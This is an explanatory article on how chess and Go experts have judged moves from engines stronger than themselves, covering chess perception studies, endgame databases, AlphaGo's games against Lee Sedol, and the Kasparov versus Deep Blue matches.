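# How expert players judged superhuman moves by AlphaGo and chess engines

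## How the quality of a move is judged in chess and Go

Chess and Go are board games in which two players take turns. Neither game has dice or hidden information, so the result depends only on the moves. For most of the history of both games, the best human players were also the best judges of a move. Then engines (programs that play the game and can also evaluate positions) became superhuman, first in chess and later in Go. Superhuman here means reliably stronger than the best human players in games without a handicap, but not necessarily perfect.

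Since the 1970s, when computers first solved chess endgames with only a few pieces, leading players have had to judge moves that were better than their own. They have often judged wrongly, dismissing strong moves and admiring weak ones. Their record bears on the general question of how experts can tell who is right when they disagree with a stronger player.

### The two games and their ranks

A chess player wins by checkmate, attacking the opponent's king so that the opponent has no legal move. If neither player can possibly give checkmate, the game is a draw under FIDE's *The Nature and Objectives of the Game of Chess*. The highest title awarded by FIDE, the International Chess Federation, is grandmaster. Under the rules FIDE has applied since 2024, a player usually earns it by achieving tournament results of a set standard over at least 27 games and reaching a rating of 2500 at some point.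 The title is valid for life. Ratings use the Elo scale, on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. A player rated 230 points above an opponent should score about 79 per cent.

Go players place black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures the opponent's stones by surrounding them, but the side with more territory wins, according to *How to surround territory*, a beginners' lesson from the Go server Pandanet. Black moves first, so White receives extra points, called komi. In the 2016 match between DeepMind's engine AlphaGo and the Korean champion Lee Sedol, komi was 7.5 points, with the half point ruling out ties, according to *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, the match log by DeepMind's head (Hassabis, 2016). When players of unequal strength meet, the weaker one may place handicap stones before the game starts. National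 associations, mostly in East Asia, certify Go professionals and rank them from 1 dan up to 9 dan.

### How an expert judges a move

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters looked at about as many possibilities as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but the ones they looked at tended to include the right move. He also found that masters could rebuild a position from a real game almost perfectly from memory after seeing it for five seconds, while weaker players could not.

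In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated his test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. They took middlegame positions with 24 to 26 pieces from books and magazines, showed each one for five seconds and asked the player to set it up from memory. On the first try, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When they arranged the pieces at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. In a second article that year, Simon and Chase (1973) reported that everyone from master to novice recalled three or four pieces from random boards.

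They explained this by proposing that the master remembers groups of pieces, which they called chunks. They treated a pause of more than two seconds between placing two pieces as the boundary of a chunk. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar types: pawn chains, castled kings and clusters of pieces of one colour. His first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces in middlegames, compared with 2.4 for the beginner. He also recalled more chunks than the others, which the theory had not predicted.

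The study had only one player at each level, and the master was out of practice. Later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards, but their large advantage on real positions has replicated well.

The master complained that some of the positions looked "unreasonable". When Chase and Simon tried nine new positions from master games, his score rose from 62 to 81 per cent of the pieces. A master's perception therefore works best on the kind of position that other trained players produce. The experiment tested memory and not the choice of moves, so it doesn't directly show that a good move with an unfamiliar shape will look bad to an expert or never come to mind. That inference is plausible, though, because Chase and Simon thought that the same quick perception supplies the moves a master goes on to examine.

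Players also rely on principles learned from teachers and books. According to a Go proverb in Go Magic's *15 Essential Proverbs Every Go Player Should Know*, the fourth line from the edge is for influence, the third for territory and the second for emergencies. Influence is strength facing the centre, which helps in later fights. Stones on the second line secure only a thin strip of territory. A Pandanet diagram shows that the same number of moves on the third and fourth lines encloses much more. Players traditionally consider a stone on the fifth line too high in the opening, because the opponent can take a comfortable territory between it and the edge.

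The same thinking applies to standard manoeuvres. In a shoulder hit, a player puts a stone diagonally next to an enemy stone to press it down towards the edge. All About Go's *The Game Phases* defines it as a move against a stone on the third line, so the new stone lands on the fourth. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game against Lee Sedol was played against a fourth-line stone and landed on the fifth. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* lists that move as the apparent turning point. Such principles had changed before. In the 1930s, Kitani Minoru, Go Seigen and other players in Japan challenged the old order of playing in the corners first, then the sides, then the centre, and some games of that period open with a stone on the centre point.

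When patterns and principles leave players unsure about a move, they calculate how the opponent could reply and what could follow. Calculation can overrule any proverb, but only as far ahead as the player can see. In the opening of a Go game, players can't see anywhere near the end.

### How an engine reaches a verdict

Every position in chess or Go has a true value, which is the result that would follow if both sides played perfectly from there. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, begins with this fact and explains why it can't be used directly. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn in a game of about 80 moves, which gives roughly 10^123 possible sequences. In Go, there are about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives roughly 10^360. An engine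 therefore searches a small part of the possible continuations, stops well before the end of the game and estimates the result from there.

The developers of Stockfish, a free chess engine much stronger than any human, explain its search by starting with the simplest form, minimax. White chooses the move that leaves White best off after Black's best reply, and Black chooses in the same way. The program looks one half-move deeper on each pass. If it checked every line, it would stall at a depth of eight or ten half-moves, so Stockfish drops or shortens lines that look poor and extends important ones, such as checks. At a nominal depth of 50 half-moves, version 15.1 examines about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 moves available per turn. Because it searches selectively, Stockfish sometimes misses a short forced checkmate that a plain exhaustive search would have found sooner.

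Go resisted this approach for decades because nobody knew how to write a good estimate of who was ahead. AlphaGo gets its estimates from two neural networks. The policy network gives each possible move a probability; DeepMind first trained it to predict human moves, and it picked the expert's move in 57 per cent of test positions. The value network estimates who will win. The program then runs many simulated continuations, and at each step it follows the move *a* with the highest total of

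Q(a) + u(a), where u(a) is proportional to P(a) / (1 + N(a)).

Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through that move, P is the probability from the policy network, and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. A move that humans would rarely play starts with a small P and gets few trials. If those trials lead to positions with high evaluations, Q rises and the search tries the move more often. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often. It can therefore choose a move that its policy network, which learned from human games, rates as very unlikely for a human. KataGo, a later free Go engine, adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search in its training games so that unexpected moves get a trial, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019).

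Chess engines report their evaluation of a position in pawns, and a score of +1.0 used to mean an advantage worth one pawn. In Stockfish, +1.0 now means a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equally strong engine, with a draw the most likely alternative, and 0.0 means an almost certain draw. The scale is a convention that the developers adjust. On 1 September 2026 they recalibrated it on about two million games (Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026)), so that an old score of 0.78 became roughly 1.00. This changed the displayed score but not the engine's choice of moves. Websites add the words "blunder" and "brilliant" that spectators see beside a move to the engine's output.

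Go engines usually report a win probability, the estimated chance that a side wins if both sides play at the engine's own level. A side can have a low win probability even when its expected score is positive. In the forum thread *Score mean versus probability*, a player who posts as xela gives the example of a player who will win by 50 points if they can kill a big enemy group and lose by 2 if they can't. If the attack works three times in ten, the average result is a win by 13.6 points, but the win probability is 30 per cent. A change in win probability also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of points. In *On using Lizzie + LZ/KataGo/minigo etc*, one KataGo user found that a two-point mistake at the start of a game lowered the win probability by about ten percentage points. The same mistake can decide a close game near the end, but may make no difference in a lopsided one.

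### Opinion, results and analysis

A disputed move can face expert opinion, the result of the game, or engine analysis.

Expert opinion is quick, and it comes with reasons that other players can examine. It is less reliable in a dispute with a stronger player, because those reasons come from the patterns and principles that the strange move calls into question. Experts may also have no settled opinion. According to a British Go Association report, Hassabis recalled that during AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, the professional commentators kept changing their minds about who was winning, while AlphaGo's own estimate climbed steadily through the second half.

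Learning how good a decision was from its result is called outcome feedback. In chess and Go, the result arrives within hours, nobody disputes it, and it does not depend on anyone's theory. But a single result reflects every move in the game. In the fifth game of the same match, a professional commentator thought AlphaGo's move 48 looked like a mistake. After AlphaGo won in 280 moves, Hassabis wrote that the apparent early mistake could have been a creative and effective new move, but the win is compatible with either reading.

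The AlphaGo team had the same difficulty when they trained the value network. They first used complete human games, in which successive positions differ by one stone and all share one result. The network memorised the results of particular games, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on but 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that AlphaGo had played against itself, and the errors were 0.226 and 0.234. Positions from one game carry much less information about winning than the same number from separate games, which is also a problem for a human player who studies one famous defeat.

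Engine analysis evaluates an individual move and shows the best continuation the engine has found, so an expert who doubts the move can enter the reply that seems to refute it and see the engine's response. The quality of the evaluation depends on the engine's version and how long it runs. If the same engine played the move, its later evaluation largely repeats the one that led it to choose the move. A different engine or a longer search is a better check, but the output is still an estimate. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compares KataGo's choices in Go endgame puzzles with those of an exact solver, which is possible only because the puzzles are small enough to solve.

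### Good moves, winning moves and strong players

People who argue about a move are often asking different questions, such as whether it was the best move available, whether it was good enough to win, or whether the player who made it is any good.

Under perfect play the only values are win, draw and loss, so a position can have many best moves, and one that wins by half a point is as good as one that wins by thirty. Human players tend to prefer a bigger win, since a large lead protects them against their own later errors. In 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top Go player, by half a point. Hassabis explained afterwards that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, not its margin (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017). In an example Irpan (2016) takes from a Go forum, AlphaGo will choose a move that wins by 1 point 90 per cent of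 the time over one that wins by 10 points 80 per cent of the time, because it considers only the chance of winning. So a move that gives up points can look like a mistake to a professional and still be the best by AlphaGo's measure. A player can also make a real mistake and still win if the lead is large or the opponent fails to punish it.

Strength is a property of the player and is usually measured over many games, though a few are enough to show which player is stronger when the gap is wide. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and between 77 and 99 per cent of its games against three of them when it gave them four handicap stones. Comparing two top chess engines takes far more games because most end in draws. Stockfish's developers describe 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws as a convincing victory, yet on FIDE's table that score corresponds to a gap of only about 60 rating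 points. Measuring strength accurately at that level typically takes tens of thousands of games, and a single move usually changes a player's results by far less than a new version of an engine does.

A grandmaster or Go professional who keeps losing to an engine therefore has good reason to distrust their low opinion of its strange moves in general. But the losses don't show which of those moves were good. AlphaGo had won three games in a row against Lee Sedol when commentators called its move 79 in the fourth game a mistake. It lost that game and won the match four to one.

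## Chess endgames solved by computer, 1977 to the 1990s

When an expert and an engine disagree about a chess move, the disagreement usually can't be settled by proof, but it can be when only a few pieces are left on the board. Starting in the late 1970s, Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, worked out the exact result of every position in a series of small endgames. Some of these results overturned what players had believed for more than a century.

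### How an endgame database works

An endgame database is a table with the exact result of every position with a few given pieces, under perfect play. As Cox (2008), in *Play Chess with God*, explains, Thompson saw that a few pieces can produce a vast number of move sequences but relatively few positions. Take king and queen against king and rook. Each of the four pieces can stand on one of 64 squares, and either side can be on move, so there are at most 2 × 64^4 positions, or about 34 million. Many of those are illegal or mirror images of others. A program can visit all the rest, working backwards from the end of the game:

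1. The program lists every legal position, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. It marks the positions in which White has just given checkmate. It can also mark those in which White has just captured a piece and reached a simpler endgame that is known to be a win.
3. It finds every position with White to move in which at least one move leads to a marked position. White wins these in one move.
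4. It finds every position with Black to move in which all legal moves lead to positions that White wins. Black loses these whatever Black does, so the program marks them too.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, and each round finds wins that take one move longer. When a round finds nothing new, White can't force a win from any of the remaining positions.

If d is the number of moves White still needs, the rule is

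d(White to move) = 1 + the smallest d White can reach,

d(Black to move) = the largest d Black can reach.

White plays the moves that win fastest, and Black plays those that delay the loss longest. The table therefore gives the result, the length of each win and the best moves for both sides.

A win in the database is proven, unlike an engine's estimate, because the program has checked every defence at every step. A player who doubts the win can try any reply and find a winning answer in the database.

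The program could still contain a mistake. According to *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988), the only known check is to build a second database from scratch and compare the two. Michie and Hayes-Michie, at the Turing Institute in Glasgow, did this for one of Thompson's endgames and needed five months to resolve discrepancies that appeared after they moved their systems to a new computer.

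Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The early databases were computed without this rule, so some of their wins take too long to count in a tournament. FIDE raised the limit for certain endgames but later returned it to 50 moves. For rook and bishop against rook, the raised limit was first 100 moves and then 75.

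The computed result holds only if both sides play perfectly. Most positions with rook and bishop against rook are theoretical draws, but the defence is difficult and the stronger side often wins in practice.

### Walter Browne against Belle

Queen against rook was one of the first endgames Thompson solved, and the result confirmed what players already believed, that the queen wins. Edward Freeborough had edited a 130-page book of analysis on the endgame in 1895, but nobody had tried to win it against a perfect defence.

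Walter Browne, an American grandmaster, volunteered and played Belle, the chess computer that Thompson had built with Joe Condon. Belle used the database to defend with the rook. *Browne v Belle*, DavidMMIX's notes on the two games, dates them to 1978, but *(Game-)tree searcher search*, an article in the journal of the International Computer Games Association, gives 1977.

In *Reference Fallible Endgame Play*, Haworth compared every move of both games with the database. Each game began from a position in which White needs 31 moves to win the rook or give checkmate, the most this endgame requires. Browne therefore had 19 moves to spare under the fifty-move rule.

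In the first game he wasted only one of them in his first 16 moves, then ten between moves 17 and 22. After move 33 he needed 18 more moves and had 17 left. He agreed to a draw on move 45, still 13 moves from winning the rook. He had never played a move that threw away the theoretical win, but he had taken too long to carry it out.

Browne studied the endgame and played again later that month, from a different starting position. This time he wasted 19 moves and captured the rook on move 50. From move 34 on, he repeated the same pattern every three moves, one rank further down the board each time, until the rook had nowhere safe to go.

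Haworth's analysis makes it doubtful that Browne had learned the endgame in a few weeks. In his model, the probability that a player chooses a move which leaves *a* moves to go is proportional to *a*^(−c), where c represents skill. Play is random at c = 0 and nearly perfect when c is very high. Haworth put Browne at roughly c = 20. At that level, a player choosing between moves that leave 20 and 21 moves to go picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time. The estimate ended up at a similar value in both games, although Browne made progress in parts of the second where he had stalled in the first.

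Browne may also have been lucky. When several defences lasted equally long, Belle apparently chose among them at random. It had four such choices in the second game, and by Haworth's model it picked the hardest one for Browne only once. Haworth thinks better choices might have earned Belle a second draw. Browne's study probably helped him, but one game won with no moves to spare can't show how much.

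Other grandmasters still had trouble with this endgame long after Thompson had solved it. In 2001 Peter Svidler had a queen against Boris Gelfand's rook in a position that is won in 13 moves with perfect play, but the game was drawn under the fifty-move rule. Alexander Morozevich and Dmitry Jakovenko reached the same position with colours reversed in 2006 and also drew.

### Two bishops against a knight

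Experts knew the correct result of queen against rook, although they had trouble achieving it, but they were wrong about two bishops against a knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive position with the knight next to its king near a corner. Players believed that both this position and the endgame as a whole were draws. Thompson's 1983 database showed that the bishops generally win and that the defence only delays the win.

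The mistake had lasted 132 years, probably in part because the results of games seemed to confirm it. The endgame is rare, and an attacker who didn't know the winning method would fail to break the defence and agree to a draw. Other players then saw the draw as more evidence that the defence worked.

Michie and Hayes-Michie were looking for an "ultra-complex domain", their term for a problem for which experts have no working concepts and could never form any. They hoped that software could eventually find such concepts and teach them to people. The endgame of two bishops against a knight looked like a candidate, and Thompson gave them access to his database.

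John Roycroft, whom they describe as the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied the endgame, whose result the chess world had got wrong for over a century. They then tested how well he could play it, and he achieved "at least partial mastery". They took this as a reason to move on to an endgame that they considered even less accessible to the human brain. Roycroft was an exceptional student, though, so his partial success is little evidence of what an ordinary grandmaster would have managed.

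It also doesn't show how much he could have explained. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought that the more complex a mental skill is, the more of it is intuitive and inaccessible even to the expert who has it. They pointed out that masters teach apprentices mostly through well-chosen examples, with little explanation. A database can supply as many examples of perfect play as anyone wants, but no explanations. If they were right about skill, a player could learn to win such an endgame without being able to say why the moves work.

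Michie and Hayes-Michie chose queen against two bishops as the harder endgame. The queen wins from most positions, in up to 71 moves, though before databases players had thought this endgame was a draw too. They took one of the longest wins from the database and asked thirteen grandmasters to divide it into phases of play. This was a sensible test, since a player who understands a long manoeuvre can usually say where one part ends and the next begins. Only three grandmasters replied, and all three asked that their comments not be used publicly.

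Michie and Hayes-Michie supposed that the complexity of the problem had awed those who didn't reply. It may have, but busy people ignore questionnaires for many reasons. The three who answered but didn't want to be quoted are better evidence of the problem's difficulty, because they seem to have had little confidence in their answers.

### Wins of more than 200 moves

In 1991 Lewis Stiller, a graduate student at Johns Hopkins University, extended computer analysis to six-piece endgames with a 10,000-line program he wrote at night while working at Los Alamos for the summer. The program ran on a supercomputer there, went through 7.7 billion moves in five hours, and proved that rook and bishop beat two knights. According to the Miami Herald's *Computer unravels chess knot* (1991), this refuted a 300-year-old belief that the endgame was a draw. The chess player and computer scientist Hans Berliner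 called Stiller a genius.

Rook and knight against two knights was even stranger. Stiller found that the side with the rook wins in 78 per cent of positions, and that the longest win takes 243 moves just to reach a simpler endgame. Thompson later found a position in the same endgame in which the quickest forced checkmate takes 262 moves. (The two figures measure different things, since the quickest way to win a piece isn't always the quickest way to checkmate.)

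Exactly one first move wins in that position, according to ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions*. It is a king move, made when the pieces aren't in contact and neither side has a direct threat. Helmut Conrady, who commented on the position, could give no reason for it. Only one move keeps the win at 11 of White's first 14 turns and at all ten turns from move 125 to move 134. In between, White can seem to make no progress for dozens of moves, appearing to hem in the black knights and then letting them go for another 30 or 40.

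Cox quotes the Dutch writer and chess player Tim Krabbé, who said that playing through this win is "like being revealed the Meaning of Life, but it's in Estonian." Krabbé thought a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned the game yesterday.

Krabbé hadn't tested anyone, but his impression fits Chase and Simon's finding that their master lost his advantage on random boards. Very few human games contain anything like move 130 of this win. Still, a grandmaster would calculate short tactics here far better than a beginner, so Krabbé's comparison is best applied to the plan behind the moves.

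The record kept growing. The page *Rook handling* (2005) in Krabbé's online chess diary reports that Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval had found a 290-move win with seven pieces.

### Accepting a verdict and understanding it

Experts readily accepted these results. The program had checked every defence, so the old view of two bishops against a knight was no longer tenable, and a player could accept that the bishops win after reading a single sentence. Understanding why they win takes much more, since a player who understands can also say which features of a position matter and use them to find a good move in a position they have never seen.

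Being able to play the endgame is a third thing, separate from the other two. Browne knew before he played that the queen wins, but he couldn't win the first game. By the end of the second he had a method that worked, at least in the positions he reached. Roycroft learned to play part of an endgame that experts had misjudged since before he was born.

How well an expert can turn computer analysis into a playing method also depends on the endgame. Mednis (1991), a grandmaster, asked for Belle's analysis of two endgames that look much alike, queen against rook and knight and queen against rook and bishop. In the first, he found an easily understood method in every position that wasn't a routine draw. In the second, the wins took "awkward or even bizarre" sequences of moves, and he could not turn the results directly into a way of playing. Since he had the same kind of perfect information about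 both, the difficulty can't lie entirely with the expert or with the lack of explanations in the database. Some wins seem to follow a plan that a person can put into words, but others may have no short explanation.

Players can be certain that a move from an endgame database is right, even if they can't explain it. Engines estimate which move is best, so they didn't offer this certainty to the grandmasters whom researchers later taught concepts from the chess engine AlphaZero, and they don't offer it to Go professionals who copy moves they can't explain.

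## Kasparov against Deep Blue, 1996 and 1997

In the 1990s Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was the highest authority on arguments about full games of chess, which endgame databases could not settle because they cover only positions with a few pieces. He played two six-game matches against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. In Philadelphia in February 1996, he became the first world champion to lose a game to a computer under tournament conditions when he lost the opening game, but he then won three and drew two to take the match 4–2. In New York in May 1997, he won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the last, so Deep Blue won the match 3.5–2.5.

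### What players expected

Before the 1997 match, most experts predicted that Kasparov would score at least four points out of six, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report by the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat (1997). The prediction was reasonable, because Kasparov had seemed to get stronger as the first match went on and had just scored 8.5 out of 11 against the world's elite at Linares in Spain. In an excerpt on the Chess Tigers website, one leading player recalls not taking computers too seriously at the time and feeling sure that Kasparov would win both matches.

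Players also believed that programs were strong at short tactics but grabbed pawns and were weak at slow positional play. Kasparov later wrote in Time magazine that he had followed the conventional wisdom of avoiding early confrontations, outmanoeuvring the machine and waiting for its positional mistakes. Schaeffer and Plaat add that he refused to believe Deep Blue could play much better than commercial programs.

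### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue searched through moves and replies, as Stockfish does, but it used 512 special-purpose chess chips, which together examined roughly 200 million positions per second. Its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), credit its success partly to the chips, search extensions that followed some lines much further than others, and a complex evaluation function. That function had more than 6,000 positional parameters, according to Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief architect. The American grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked full-time on the machine's chess knowledge from August 1996. Deep Blue also had a large stock of prepared opening moves.

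IBM published Deep Blue's logs in 2000. Albert Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, compared some of them with grandmaster John Nunn's notes and the output of a later engine, Komodo 8. At move 26 of the second game in 1997, Deep Blue pushed its f-pawn two squares, opening a second front while already pressing on the other side of the board. Nunn thought the move was stunning for a computer, and none of the home programs he tried found it within tournament time limits.

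The log makes the decision look much less impressive. At a search depth of nine half-moves, Deep Blue ranked the pawn push first. At ten it switched to a bishop retreat, which it scored at 0.45 pawns against 0.41 for the push. At eleven the push led again, by 0.46 to 0.43, and then time ran out. Albert Silver writes that the machine never considered anything else, but the log he prints shows the switch. Komodo 8 ranks the bishop retreat higher. If the search had stopped one step earlier, Deep Blue would have played the retreat instead of the push that stunned Nunn.

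Nunn could also be too harsh. In the first game he called a pawn move by Deep Blue, 10...h6, "worse than useless". Komodo 8's top choice is the same as Nunn's, but it rates 10...h6 as perfectly playable and the position as level.

### What a six-game match could prove

The 1997 match did not establish that Deep Blue was the stronger player. Suppose that two players are exactly equal and draw half their games. Each then scores 0, ½ or 1 in a game with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, which is the same as tossing two coins and counting half a point for each head. Six games are twelve tosses, and a player needs at least seven heads to win the match. The probability is

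½ × (1 − C(12,6) / 2^12) ≈ 0.39,

where C(12,6) = 924 is the number of ways to get exactly six heads. A machine no better than Kasparov would therefore have won such a match about two times in five. Over both matches Kasparov scored 6.5 points to Deep Blue's 5.5, although IBM had improved the machine in between.

Schaeffer and Plaat admired Deep Blue but concluded that it had not yet shown it was better than the best humans. They thought Kasparov had played the better chess in 1997 and failed to convert his chances. Analysis soon after the fourth game found at least one win that he had missed, and the third part of Albert Silver's *Komodo 8* (2015) also reports a missed win. IBM declined a rematch and retired the machine.

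Kasparov therefore had much less reason to defer to Deep Blue than a grandmaster has to defer to today's engines. He had to judge its moves one by one, and he could not see how it had chosen them.

### The rook move in game 1

By move 44 of the first game, Kasparov was winning. He had a rook and a bishop against two rooks, but also two pawns side by side on the sixth rank, each two steps from becoming a queen. Deep Blue moved a rook to d1, where it neither gave check nor helped stop the pawns. Kasparov pushed one of them, and Deep Blue resigned.

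Fifteen years later Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told the statistician Nate Silver that the rook move came from a bug. According to a 2012 news item on MacSurfer, the program could not settle on a move, so it chose one at random. Campbell said that the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue". According to Boyd (2015), of the University of Houston, Silver argued that Kasparov took the strange move for a sign of superior intelligence and that it badly shook his confidence.

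Campbell was in a good position to know whether there had been a bug, but it is more doubtful that Deep Blue chose a move at random. In the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the chess programmer Robert Hyatt questioned whether anyone would write an engine that ever picks a random move, and said that neither he nor Hsu would.

The effect on Kasparov is even harder to establish. Schaeffer and Plaat describe him as exuberant after the game, in which Deep Blue had played just as he expected. Explaining his defeat in Time, he wrote that the second game had left a scar and spoiled his concentration. The rook move could have impressed him privately that evening, but in the reports from 1997, the second game plays a far larger part in his collapse.

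Later accounts have also mixed up the two games. Finley, writing for Wired in 2012, places the bug at either the end of the first game or the start of the second. He links it to grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's praise for a refined move "of defending while ahead". But Deep Blue was losing when it played the rook move, so Seirawan must have meant a different move. ChessBase connects his remark with the second game.

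The rook move at move 44 made little difference to the game. A rook check on f5 was the more natural try, but in the analysis in ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, White's king steps to e3 and White then gets a new queen. A user of the forum thread *Deep Blue - Kasparov, 1997 game 2* ran the first game through Stockfish 14.1 and listed Deep Blue's errors at moves 22, 34 and 36, but not 44, presumably because the game was already lost. The move was a malfunction, so if Kasparov did see deep calculation in it, he was mistaken.

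### The quiet moves in game 2

The second game is better documented. After 35 moves each side had a queen, two rooks, a bishop and seven pawns. Pawns blocked the centre, and Deep Blue's rooks stood one behind the other on the a-file, ready to break through. Kasparov, playing Black, was short of space.

White could attack Black's pawns at once by moving the queen to b6, and The Independent reported that the grandmasters watching predicted this move. The drawback, Nunn explained in his notes, is that Black, in return for two pawns, can advance the e-pawn to e4, which opens the way for the queen and creates considerable counterplay. Kasparov liked to bait computers with pawns like this, and most programs of the time, including Fritz and Hiarcs, took them.

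Deep Blue first exchanged a pair of pawns on b5 (36.axb5 axb5) and then ended Kasparov's counterplay by putting its bishop on e4 (37.Be4), directly in front of the pawn he needed to advance. Nunn called the bishop move cruel. In Time, Kasparov wrote that the machine had refused a short-term advantage and shown "a very human sense of danger". He thought the moment might mark a revolution in computer science and even earn the team a Nobel Prize.

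Schaeffer and Plaat give a much more ordinary explanation. Deep Blue normally took about three minutes a move, but it spent around fifteen on 37.Be4. It first selected queen to b6, but that move's score fell as the search went deeper, because the continuations now included Kasparov's compensation for his pawns. The bishop move kept White's gains without those concessions. The search went deep enough to show this, so the choice required no sense of danger.

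Kasparov's camp remembered the timing differently. Michael Khodarkovsky, who was part of it, and Shamkovich wrote in *A new era* that the fifteen-minute think came before move 35, when Deep Blue gave up a bishop for a knight. They found the sudden change of pace suspicious. Whichever move it preceded, a long think would also be expected from a program whose preferred move had just dropped in value.

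Analysis with later engines confirms that Deep Blue played well here. In *Deep Blue's cheating move* (2015), Albert Silver reports that Houdini 4, Stockfish 6 and Komodo 8 all choose 36.axb5. But the feared queen move, 36.Qb6, was also fine if White followed it with the same bishop move instead of taking pawns. Komodo 8 evaluates its main line there at 0.97 for White, compared with 0.84 after 36.axb5.

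One move later, with the a-pawns gone, the choice was critical. Stockfish 14.1 scores 37.Be4 at 2.28, the queen move at 0.64, and White's next two options as level, according to the forum thread that also lists the errors from game 1. So the experts who admired 37.Be4 were right about the move. The pawn exchange before it, which ChessBase's article on the match documentary calls the "hand of god" move, was one of two good ways to reach the same goal.

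Kasparov drew the wrong conclusion about the player. He thought that a program would take the pawns, so one that didn't had to be something new or have a human behind it. But his idea of how programs played may have come from too few of them. A user who posts as dkl in the forum thread suggests that it came from Fritz, a notorious pawn-grabber that Kasparov knew through his relations with ChessBase, its publisher. When dkl tested two old programs on the position, Fritz 5.32 did not find the bishop move, but Rebel 8.0, which came out in 1996, found it within an hour. The test shows that software from before the match could find the move, but not that an ordinary PC could have played it in a tournament game, because dkl ran the programs in emulation on a modern computer and did not work out how long a 1996 PC would have needed.

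### The resignation

Kasparov, playing Black, resigned eight moves after the bishop move. Material was level, with queen, rook, bishop and six pawns each, but White's queen and rook had broken into his position and were attacking his queen. If he exchanged queens, White would recapture with a pawn that he couldn't stop without losing a ruinous amount of material. The Independent's column on the game called Black totally helpless in that line.

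By the next day, players on the internet had found that Black had a better option than exchanging. Black's queen could go to e3, deep in White's position, and let White take the bishop on d6. Black then moves the rook to e8. If White defends the bishop on e4 by retreating it to f3, Black's queen can check White's king endlessly, which draws the game. A second column in The Independent discusses White's best attempt to avoid this, moving a pawn to h4 to give the king an escape square, and Black's reply of moving a pawn to h5, which still seems to save Black.

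Kasparov's assistants waited until he had drunk a glass of wine at lunch before telling him that he could have drawn the game he resigned. Schaeffer and Plaat write that he thought for five minutes and then conceded that he had missed a draw. He later said he had never resigned a drawn position before.

Deep Blue had missed it as well, according to its log. It searched twelve half-moves deep, predicted that Kasparov would exchange queens and evaluated its advantage at 1.62 pawns. Albert Silver calls Deep Blue's last move, 45.Ra6, a terrible blunder and says 45.Ra1 was correct. Once the rook is on a6, Komodo 8's evaluation of White's advantage falls from about 2 pawns to 0.40 within seconds.

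The draw in this position is less certain than most retellings suggest. Hyatt, who took part in the original analysis, recalled in the forum thread that he and others worked all night with every computer they had to convince people of the draw. He thought at least two programs had confirmed it after nearly 24 hours. Uri Blass, another poster, didn't believe there was a forced draw. He thought the programs had scored the position as level mainly because material was equal, and that White keeps some advantage by checking with the queen on c7 and then returning it to c6. He offered to play White's side by correspondence, though he wasn't sure he would win. In the 2017 thread *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, Ignacio and another user were still arguing about an endgame that can arise from this defence. One user's version of Stockfish showed White winning easily, while the other user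 had three engines that scored it as level (0.00).

The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls the position "possibly drawn", which seems about right. The position has twenty pieces, too many for any endgame database to resolve. Even if Blass is correct, Kasparov resigned a game he had a fair chance of saving.

Schaeffer and Plaat think Kasparov resigned to end the humiliation. Respect for the machine may also have played a part, since a player who believes his opponent has calculated everything has little reason to look for a way to save the game. Deep Blue made both its best move of the match and its worst oversight in this win, and no one could have told them apart from the result alone.

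### Suspicion and apology

After the third game Kasparov suggested in public that human players might have been making Deep Blue's moves. He could not understand how a machine that found 37.Be4, which he thought only the world's top players could find, had then missed an "easy" draw. Schaeffer and Plaat point out that Kasparov had missed the draw too. They explain that Deep Blue's search was deep enough to show why the bishop move was good, but not deep enough to find the repeated checks that led to the draw. A human grandmaster who understood enough to find the bishop move would usually also look for the draw, and Kasparov expected the same of the machine.

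Both the suspicion and the talk of a Nobel Prize rested on the belief that ordinary search could not have produced the move. Campbell was livid at the accusation. IBM did little to dispel the suspicion, since it did not give Kasparov the complete printouts he asked for. IBM was also his opponent and the sponsor of the match, so it paid everyone who was supposed to be impartial.

In 2015 a commenter signing as Joel Benjamin wrote under Albert Silver's article that IBM had given him copies of the logs in 1997 and had seen no urgency in publishing them. Another reader quoted Benjamin as saying that every move Deep Blue played appears in the logs as its top choice just beforehand. That reader replied that IBM could have edited the logs before releasing them. Nobody has produced evidence that it did, but logs from IBM, the accused party, would not persuade someone who already distrusted the company.

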